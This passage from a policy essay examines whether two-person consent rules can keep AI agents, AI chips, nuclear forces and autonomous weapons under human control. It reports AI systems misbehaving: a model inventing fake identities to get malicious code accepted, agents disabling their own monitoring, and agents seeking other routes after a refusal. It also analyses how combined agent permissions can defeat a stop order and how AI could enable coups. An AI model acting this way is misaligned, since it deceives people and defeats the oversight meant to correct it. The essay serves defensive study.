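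Both approvers also normally work for the same company. Requiring two approvals is enough to stop a rogue engineer, but the company's leaders can instruct or replace both approvers. Protecting the weights from theft also doesn't limit what the leaders do with the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that governance of how companies use their most advanced systems internally "appears absent". They warned that a company could use such systems to accumulate power without anyone outside noticing.

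They proposed rules on who may use the systems and for what, and two bodies to oversee decisions about internal use. They also wanted companies to share information with government agencies. These measures would make secret misuse harder, but a company could replace the members of a body it appoints, as Nixon could replace his attorney general. The root key's crypto officers are harder to pressure because they do not work for ICANN.

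### Chips that need outside signatures

Some researchers have proposed a counterpart to Harold Agnew's lock for the specialized chips that train and run large AI models. Each chip would not run certain work, or accept new rules about what it may run, until it received digital signatures from several outside parties. These might be governments, or a mix of governments, companies and independent bodies.

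The chip would store each party's public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. When a request arrived, a protected part of the chip would count the valid signatures and unlock the main processor only if there were enough. A thief who opened the chip would not find the private keys needed to sign, whereas an ordinary combination lock contains its own combination. As in Agnew's design, the check would have to block the only path the work can take.

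In January 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described chips that would stop working unless a regulator issued a new license after a certain amount of use. If several parties had to sign each license, none of them could keep the chips running alone. But any group large enough to block a license could shut the chips down, and so could a failure that stopped the signatures from arriving. This would be a serious danger if hospitals or power companies depended on the chips.

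The other version requires signatures only to change the rules. In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which a secure processor next to the AI chip checks that the chip's work follows agreed rules. Any change to the rules could require approval from several parties, such as the governments that had signed a treaty. If they stopped cooperating, the chips would keep running under the old rules. This is safer for the people who depend on the chips, but nobody could then quickly tighten a rule that proved too weak.

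If rival governments held the keys, one of Simmons's compartmented schemes would suit them better than a simple k-of-n rule.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 against building remote off switches into its products, saying that hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Requiring several parties' signatures weakens this objection, because stealing one party's key would not be enough to shut down a chip. The objection still partly holds, because all chips of one model would share the same checking circuit, and one flaw in it could disable the safeguard on all of them at once or let an attacker shut them all down.

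Many of the components needed for multi-party approval on AI chips already exist. Chips commonly run control software only if it carries the manufacturer's signature, and some AI chips can prove to a remote computer which software they are running. But a manufacturer's signature gives only one party's consent, and no AI chip on the market is publicly known to require signatures from several outside parties.

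Protection against physical attack is weaker still. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips do not promise that their chips can withstand attacks on the hardware. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, important protections also depend on a separate processor in the host computer. That might be acceptable when the owner wants the protection, but a chip that enforces outsiders' consent has to resist its owner, who possesses it and has plenty of time to attack it. Manufacturers need years to develop new hardware features and must design them in before production begins.

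The closest equivalent to a permissive action link in regular computer use is probably the security module that holds the internet's root key, since it does nothing until three outsiders' cards are inserted. The module signs only a few small files at each ceremony, in a guarded room with technicians present, whereas an AI data center would need the same assurance for tens of thousands of chips running day and night.

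## Which assumptions hold when the actor to be stopped is an AI

A two-person rule stops a rogue technician only if the approvers judge independently and understand what they are approving. The dangerous act must also be impossible without their consent, the technician must be unable to tamper with the lock, and there must be time to ask for approval. Nuclear forces have spent decades trying to keep people from undermining these conditions. The threats to them are different when the actor is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages and using other software.

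### Permissions that someone can list

In one respect, an AI agent should be easier to contain than a person, because it can act only through the accounts, tools and machines it can reach. Its operator can in principle list these, withhold the ones it doesn't need and record every use of the rest. No commander can list everything a technician in a no-lone zone might do by hand or with help from friends. The AI's operator can also test the same agent in thousands of situations and cut off its access at any moment.

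*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that works partly this way. Its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. At the standard setting, they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter their permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. However, users can choose a different setting that lets the agents act without confirmation.

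Many organizations have not used this advantage. According to *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the model itself or improvised checks in the surrounding software usually determine whether an agent may act, and no standard authorization layer exists between them. The paper cites an industry study in which 90% of government organizations lacked controls that limit an agent to a stated purpose.

Unlike most employees, software agents also routinely respond to a refusal by looking for another way to finish the task. A technician who tried other doors after a guard turned him away would soon lose his certification. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, saw the agent continue with another approach, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. A refusal therefore has to block the outcome as well as the particular request.

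### Persuading the approvers

A human insider has to win over approvers one at a time, and any of them might report the attempt to the authorities. An AI that talks to every approver could influence all of them at once, and so could cause all their checks to fail together.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current AI systems are. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment,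 AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

These were members of the public discussing politics or charity, so the results may not carry over to trained officers deciding whether to release a code. AI's effect on people's opinions may also be a poor guide to its effect on what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and behavior.

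*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes an incident closer to the approver's situation. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, the model tried to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, although nobody had told it to. It invented identities, one of which endorsed another's proposal. People noticed, and the attempt failed. Anyone enforcing a rule that counts approvers would have to check that each one is a real and separate person, which the Air Force can take for granted when two people walk into a room.

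Levy and colleagues list military decision support, autonomous weapons and critical infrastructure among the settings where such persuasion would be most dangerous, but they developed scenarios only for AI companies. They asked eight researchers to rank five of these scenarios by risk, and nearly every scenario received every rank. The pessimists tended to assume that the AI had already overcome practical obstacles, such as monitoring and the need to keep up a long deception, while the optimists doubted that it could. The survey had too few respondents and too little agreement to give a usable estimate of the danger.

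One remedy is to restrict how an AI communicates with approvers. In the debating experiments, AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Even then, an approver would face an AI as persuasive as a champion debater. It would be safer to let the AI submit only a short form with fixed fields, and to have at least one approver who never converses with it. Physical custody also helps, because a persuaded approver who must collect a key from a guarded room will meet colleagues who have not heard the AI's arguments.

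Organizations could use AI systems as approvers because software does not tire, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers the same 1,000 questions about the meaning of short texts. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* is equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The correlation here was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten AI judges is equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that varying the developer or the style of instruction did not remove the shared errors.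 Both papers tested judgments about text, and people often disagreed about the answers to Kohli's questions, so the figures could differ for permission requests. Even so, unanimous approval by a panel of AI systems is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

### Approving without understanding

The Air Force counts someone as a second person only if they can recognize a wrong step. People who supervise AI agents often have to approve commands they barely read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

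Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

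If two such testers had judged independently, and either could have refused, they would have stopped about 25% of the dangerous commands. Two tired testers would have stopped about 10%, so a second approver adds little when both approve commands without checking them carefully.

Anthropic also showed the same commands to an AI reviewer, which blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI missed. Requiring consent from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did worse on the commands the AI missed than on the rest, so even a human and an AI do not necessarily fail independently.

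These results warrant caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and was about to make the automated reviewer the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and they might have been more careful with their own projects. The reviewer also did worse against people trying to beat it than its headline figure might suggest. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of a set of attacks that an outside firm, Apollo Research, had designed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

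A similar decline may occur over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Comments per review fell by 22% from the reviewers' first reviews to their last. Approval of code written by people fell during the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation but acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Better code would also have given reviewers less to comment on.

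Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Another problem besides inattention is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. It leads people to act on bad advice and to miss problems that the machine failed to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data and corrected wrong ones less often when doing so took extra effort. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites another experiment, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure programs but were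 more likely to believe that their programs were secure.

A better display can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
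| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Approvers with more information also refused slightly more legitimate requests. Even with the best display, they approved about a quarter of unsafe requests.

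The Bybit theft showed that a clear display does not help if an attacker controls it. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval is a real second safeguard only if it states exactly what it permits and someone who has compromised the agent cannot produce it. A separate device that the agent cannot alter could meet both conditions if it shows the request in terms people can understand. Approvers could also record their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance.

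Another common proposal is to ask users for approval less often and only about important things. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its individual requests, so they evidently engaged more with plans. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they caught.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some decided on each action separately. Others first set rules to always allow, never allow, or ask about each kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rule-setters received about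 11 requests instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group, they had approved 133 when asked.

The simulated day was probably too short for much fatigue to set in, so it does not fully test the proposal. It does suggest that an organization should measure how its approvers perform instead of assuming that a lighter workload will make them careful. The organization could do this by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did.

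### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Hossain and colleagues give an example of a request that looks safe by itself. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice details into a report, then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file's name is unremarkable. Sending the report would disclose details the user has forbidden the agent to share, but an approver who sees only this last step can't know that.

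Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, examine the same problem among several agents. They imagine a government that runs some of its computing infrastructure with five AI agents. Civilian authorities have lawfully ordered a high-risk AI workload to stop, and the analysis starts just after it has stopped. Each agent has a narrow job:

| Agent | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Designate a workload as critical |
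| Scheduler | Classify a workload as critical and create a standby copy of it |
| Cyber defense | Flag an official who is missing from the command roster |
| Identity | Suspend a flagged official's access and extend emergency roles |
| Continuity | Restart critical workloads in certain circumstances |

The stop order covers only the copies of the workload that were on the register when the official issued it, and it becomes void if the system flags that official as suspicious.

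The workload can start running again in two ways. In one, the scheduler classifies it as critical and creates a standby copy, which the order does not cover. The continuity agent then starts the copy, because its job is to keep critical services available. In the other, the planning agent designates the workload as critical and the cyber defense agent flags the official, which voids the order. The continuity agent then restarts the original. Each agent acts within its permissions, and each permission has a sensible purpose.

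No agent can defeat the stop alone from the starting position. Only the continuity agent can restart anything, and it cannot create the circumstances that allow a restart. But the five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents as groups of one, and 10 of these can defeat the stop. Eight of the 10 include both the scheduler and the continuity agent. The other two include the planning, cyber defense and continuity agents without the scheduler.

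The agents hold some of these permissions because of four emergency powers, each approved by a different office. None of the four alone lets the workload restart, but two of the six possible pairs do, and 7 of the 16 possible combinations contain at least one of those pairs. Several parties have therefore consented, but each office consented only to its own power, and nobody was asked about the combination.

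Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand, without code or experiments, and the agents in their model do not learn, plan or conspire. The figure of 10 in 31 is a count of groups within one architecture that they constructed, not a probability, and other rules would give a different count. They acknowledge that the rule under which a flag voids the order is an assumption. The standby copy is more realistic, because common data center management software continually restores services to a declared state and can undo a shutdown if nobody changes the declaration. It is unknown whether real systems contain such combinations.

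The model is still useful for deciding where a consent rule should go. Dividing the permissions among five agents provides no protection by itself, since a single agent with all of them could reach exactly the same results. Separation of duties helps because it makes a permission depend on who did what before. For example, if the scheduler could not copy a workload it had classified as critical, restarting through a standby copy would take three agents instead of two.

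Such a rule makes the combination harder but still possible, and conditions left over from earlier events can make it easier again. If the workload is already marked as critical and a standby copy already exists, the continuity agent can restart the workload on its own. Someone who reviewed each agent only from a clean start would miss this. Sahoo and Shenk therefore want emergency markings to expire and a different party to renew emergency roles.

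Repeating the stop order is not enough either, because the continuity agent can restart the workload again. Restarting is the one act that every route needs, so restarts should require consent, just as Agnew put his lock on a circuit that every use of the bomb depended on. Sahoo and Shenk propose a final stop that agents cannot edit or void. To be reliable, it must also cover copies and successors, block workloads of unknown origin, and prevent restarts whenever nobody can confirm that they are allowed. The last condition would delay some legitimate restarts during a breakdown, when they may be needed most.

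Some experimental evidence supports tracking combinations automatically, though only for single agents. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where the contents of each file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### When AI systems maintain the lock

A technician cannot rewrite a permissive action link from outside the weapon. But people or programs must write, update and operate software locks, and AI systems now do much of this work. Levy and colleagues expect AI to help people decide whether to deploy a monitor for AI, what permissions to give an agent, and even whether to accept changes to an AI's own training code. Like the Strategic Air Command with the Minuteman switches, an AI in that position could make a lock useless without breaking any rule.

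ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers an October report in which OpenAI described two cases of agents weakening safety monitoring during routine coding work. A safeguard that agents can edit may therefore fail even if no agent plans to seize control.

AI-operated safeguards also have benefits. Anthropic uses its automated reviewer by default for its own staff's work in Claude Code. In one case, the reviewer stopped an agent from granting full administrative control when someone had asked for read-only access to billing records. The experiment with paid testers suggests that replacing such a reviewer with tired people could make things worse. It makes more sense to keep the AI reviewer for everyday work and put a separate lock, which no AI can change, on the few acts that could give an agent lasting control.

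Physical custody is the most direct way to do this. If an act needs a key held in an offline device, as with the internet's root key, changing software elsewhere cannot supply the key. The program inside the device should be short enough for people to check completely and should rarely need updating. This is practical for a lock that only has to recognize a valid code, but much less so for software that must recognize new kinds of attack, because that software needs frequent changes.

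For software that does have to change, organizations can separate the duties of writing, approving and installing it. The Air Force already keeps companies that build a weapon system from carrying out its studies of unauthorized launch. By the same reasoning, the AI that wrote a safeguard should not certify it. Choosing a reviewer from another developer is sensible, but that reviewer is less independent than it appears because models share errors.

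Everything the lock relies on must also be independent. Sahoo and Shenk point out that a supposedly separate control is not independent if it verifies identities through the same system as the agents it controls. In their model, the official record still shows the stop order as accepted after the order has become void. The authorities would need a separate source of information, such as their own measurements of what the machines are running, to find out that the workload had restarted. Logs are one of the main reasons to think that an AI is easier to contain than a person, but they are useful only if they are accurate and the AI cannot change them.

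### Time to ask

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds to decide with the shortest description and 33 seconds with the display that worked best. At 33 seconds each, one person can judge about 109 requests an hour without a break. If a hundred agents each made one request a minute, reviewing the requests would take 55 people, or 110 if every request needed two approvers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that more agents make the activity harder to interpret, because a single decision may be spread across several of them.

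Requests can wait for review much longer than the review itself takes. For the code reviewers Yu and colleagues followed, the median time between an agent's submission and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was probably spent in a queue. Delays like this pressure organizations to let agents act first and be checked afterwards.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that an agent may finish an action before a monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. OpenAI therefore advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

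Giving approvers more time might not improve their decisions much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is about pathologists who use AI, reports that the evidence is mixed on whether time pressure worsens automation bias. The effect may depend on the task.

Unlike a missile crew, though, an AI agent can usually wait for consent. Deleting a database or changing someone's access rights usually isn't urgent, and a delay mainly results in lost work. If only one action in a thousand needed consent, the hundred agents would produce six requests an hour, and a pair of approvers could spend ten minutes on each.

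Organizations can get closer to that ratio by letting agents work freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment where they can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that this reduced Claude Code's requests for permission by 84%. It works only if someone sets up the sandbox correctly. Letting users tick a box to stop being asked is easier, but it gradually expands what the agent can do without anyone deciding that it should. Approving a whole plan in advance also saves time, but the approvers may miss a harmful combination of actions that emerges only as the agent carries out the plan.

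Any system that requires consent only for important actions also needs a way to decide which actions are important. That decision must not be left to the agent, which could avoid ever needing consent by classifying its own requests as routine. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, the scheduler can classify a workload as critical, and this is one of the steps that lets the workload restart.

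## Where consent rules could protect military systems and infrastructure

Consent rules suit actions that are rare, discrete, grave, hard to reverse and able to wait a few minutes. Rarity keeps approvers attentive. If an army or a power company required two people's consent for everything, its approvers would soon tire and agree to anything. A lock can block a discrete action at one identifiable step. The action should be grave enough to justify keeping approvers on call, and hard to reverse, because people can undo other mistakes afterwards.

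| Action | Rare? | Discrete? | Grave and hard to reverse? | Can it wait minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before a first strike, yes; under attack, barely |
| Activating an autonomous force | Yes, if the force normally stays switched off | Yes, if designers build in one activation step | Yes, if the force might ignore a recall | Usually, but not in a surprise attack |
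| Changing such a force's software or command structure | Changes of command, yes; software updates, no | Yes | Yes | Yes, often for days |
| Choosing a single target | Not in a large war | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Disconnecting a whole power grid | Yes | Only if the commands pass through one point | Yes | Usually |
| Tripping a protection relay | No | Yes | Rarely | No |

An autonomous force is one whose weapons can select and attack targets without further human input. Changing who commands it meets every part of the test. This may also be the hardest of these actions to reverse, because once the force answers to someone else, it may ignore an order to change back.

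Consent rules fail most clearly for protection relays. A relay detects a fault on a power line, such as a short circuit, and makes a circuit breaker cut off the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. Waiting for human approval would wreck equipment. But a relay acts on settings that engineers entered beforehand, and changing the settings of hundreds of relays at once is rare, serious and can wait for approval. So when an action is too fast or too frequent for a consent rule, the rule can cover the settings instead. However, one approval then governs thousands of later actions, in conditions the approvers may not have imagined.

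The test also looks at one action at a time, so it can miss permitted steps that add up to a seizure of control.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Several countries have promised that people will control the use of their nuclear weapons. Lin's 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* collects the main statements. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Britain promised human political control "at all times", and France joined both countries in a statement much like the American one. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

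None of these promises requires a second person. They keep a machine from deciding, and a president who decides alone satisfies them.

Lin thinks they leave too much open even about machines. He imagines a fully automated chain from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader is a human in the loop, but his only information comes from the system. A second official who read the same recommendation would add little. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which produced a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have treated the tape as a real attack, since the tape was made to imitate one. People needed information from outside the system to recognize the mistake, and a second approver today would need it too.

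Lin proposes five principles:

1. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command and control.
2. Governments should judge the risks of AI together with the forces it would help to control. A country without vulnerable missile silos, for example, has less reason to launch on a mistaken warning.
3. Governments should not rely on international agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces.
4. Each country can reduce the risks from its own use of AI.
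5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

He bases the third principle on the difficulty of verification. Inspectors can count silos and submarines in satellite images, but they cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a government could easily disguise that code. The proposals for AI chips that need outside signatures are partly an attempt to solve this problem.

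For the fourth, Lin lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky, including low stakes, time for people to review the output, a clear way to tell whether the output is right, and the ability to carry on without the AI. Predicting which parts will fail meets most of these conditions, but recommending a course of action in a war meets few.

His examples for the fifth are AI systems that watch for warning signs in the records of people with nuclear duties and that recognize authorized people by features such as how they walk. Both could strengthen a two-person rule by keeping unsuitable people out. But if the same system helped select every approver, an error in it could affect all of them.

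American law on AI and nuclear safeguards is fairly weak. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 included a policy statement that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (quoted in Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*). The safeguards it names include requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision. General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command, repeated the promise to keep a human "in the loop" to senators in March 2025.

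In June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's main directive on AI in national security and its guidance, which had expressly barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from the loop in nuclear decisions. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex that may mention them.

Congress could make the promise binding. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defense authorization act would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It omits the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. In mid-October the act still existed only as one version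 passed by the House and another from the Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon already has a multi-party rule for autonomous weapons. Under its Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military uses them in operations (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

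This rule is a good check on a weapons program with overconfident leaders, but a poor check on the top of the government, because all of these officials serve under the same president. It also applies to a type of weapon, not to each time a commander deploys it. One commander can meet the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

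The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need if one of the officials requests it. Since the 2026 authorization act, the Pentagon has had to notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of a waiver, giving its reasons, the weapon concerned and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Notification can't replace consent, because a military operation can be over before the notice is due.

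The directive is only Pentagon policy. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. The two versions of the next authorization act would put more into law. The House version would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate committee's more detailed version would require manual control, ways to intervene and records of how a weapon selected its targets. These measures would help a person control a machine but would not require that person to get anyone else's consent.

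The June memorandum also limits who could hold a second key. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* connects the memorandum to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, and observes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command. The ban on unapproved changes is a useful consent rule because it forbids a supplier's engineer from secretly altering a weapon's software. But any second key to the weapon's use would have to belong to someone in government, such as another department, Congress or a court.

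The Pentagon is bringing its drone programs under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining an internal memorandum of November 30 that schedules the command's first operations for October 1, 2027, under a four-star commander. The Senate Armed Services Committee has backed a similar command. The approved mission is largely about building and sustaining drones, so it is unclear how many of them the commander would control in battle. If the new headquarters also controls the software and the list of people whose orders the drones accept, a consent rule would be best applied to changes to that list. Officials could write the rule before the command starts work.

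### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

That is one target every 86 seconds, but the pace alone does not show that human approval was a formality. A single pair of approvers could have done little more than read each target's name, but 42 pairs on duty at all times could have given each target an hour's attention. Staffing those pairs in three shifts would have taken about 250 people. Planners may also have examined many of the targets before the war.

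One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike, The Next Web reported in June.

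These accounts can all be true, because software can work exactly as designed on an outdated record of what a building is for, and a human can then approve the result. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. A second reviewer who independently catches half of these errors leaves five. If both reviewers consult the same outdated record, all 10 may get through, and adding more reviewers who rely on that record may not help.

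For single targets, fresh information therefore matters more than another approver. One reviewer could check each target against a source that the targeting system does not use, such as a recent image or a separate list of schools and hospitals. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, it might also help to let anyone who raises a warning pause the strike until someone answers it. A two-person rule could still protect the targeting system's settings, such as how old an image may be or who can take a building off the list of protected sites. These settings change infrequently, and one bad change could affect hundreds of strikes.

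### Coups without soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers remain loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If machines that obey one person replace those soldiers, that person may not need to persuade anyone to support a coup.

Military commanders can refuse orders, and that check could be lost. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders refused or stalled, and lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law within about three hours. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later article from the research group that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, says the refusals probably prevented something worse.

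Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The designers could make the machines answer to one leader. Someone could secretly train them to be loyal to a person outside the chain of command. A hacker could take them over. Or a head of state or company could quickly and secretly build their own robot force. The argument concerns AI more capable than human experts and machines that can fully replace soldiers. It does not require the whole army to be automated, since small forces have often been enough. According to a history that Davidson and colleagues cite, ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

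They suggest two ways to restore the need for other people's cooperation. One is to divide the machines among many junior officers, so that a general needs those officers' cooperation to use a large force. The other is to let a large force operate as a single unit but require several people to approve its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

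Dividing command among many officers and requiring joint consent carry different risks. If 100 officers each command 1 percent of the machines, any of them can misuse that share alone. Suppose that 2 percent of the force is enough for a coup, and that each officer has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to join one. The chance that at least two are willing is then about 26 percent, though they would still have to find each other and the other officers would have to stand aside. If orders to the whole force instead need approval from three of five people, each with the same 1 percent chance of being willing, the chance that at least three are willing is only about 1 in 100,000, but those three would control all of it. It therefore makes sense to let junior officers command small units but require joint consent for any operation that brings many units together.

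Neither arrangement works if the machines do not follow it. Consent rules mainly address the first of the four routes, in which the command structure gives one person too much power. A machine with a secret loyalty could act without the required approvals, a hacker might forge them, and a private robot army would have no such rule. Davidson and colleagues recommend other measures for these dangers, including audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers, and government oversight of factories that could quickly switch to making weapons. They also want people to have a remote off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment.

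They also suggest forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. The Forethought article similarly proposes technical limits on where the weapons can operate, as well as multi-party authorization and a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command. A geographical limit needs no approvers during a crisis, but someone still has to be able to change it, and that change should require several people's consent.

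The argument depends on how much of an army machines will replace, which nobody knows. But dividing control is much easier before an automated force exists than afterwards, when someone would have to give up power.

### Control systems for infrastructure

Some industrial equipment already supports two-person approval. The main international standard for securing industrial control systems, IEC 62443, calls the function "dual approval" and applies it to actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. The standard's example is changing a set point, the target value a controller tries to maintain, such as the pressure in a vessel. It advises against dual approval when safety requires an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown.

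The standard requires systems to support two approvals for an action only at the highest of its four security levels, which is meant to protect against attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation. From the third level up, systems must let a supervisor override the normal permissions for a limited time. As with NIST's control for computer systems, the owner decides which actions need two approvals.

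The consent check for a power grid has to be separate from the computers operators use, as an attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 shows. Intruders took control of operators' computers at three power companies, opened circuit breakers remotely, and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Requiring a second approval on those same computers might not have stopped them. A separate device, placed between the control room and the substations, would have had a better chance if it blocked large disconnections until someone elsewhere approved them.

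Suppose the operator of a grid with a demand of 12,000 megawatts wants such a rule. The figures here are illustrative.

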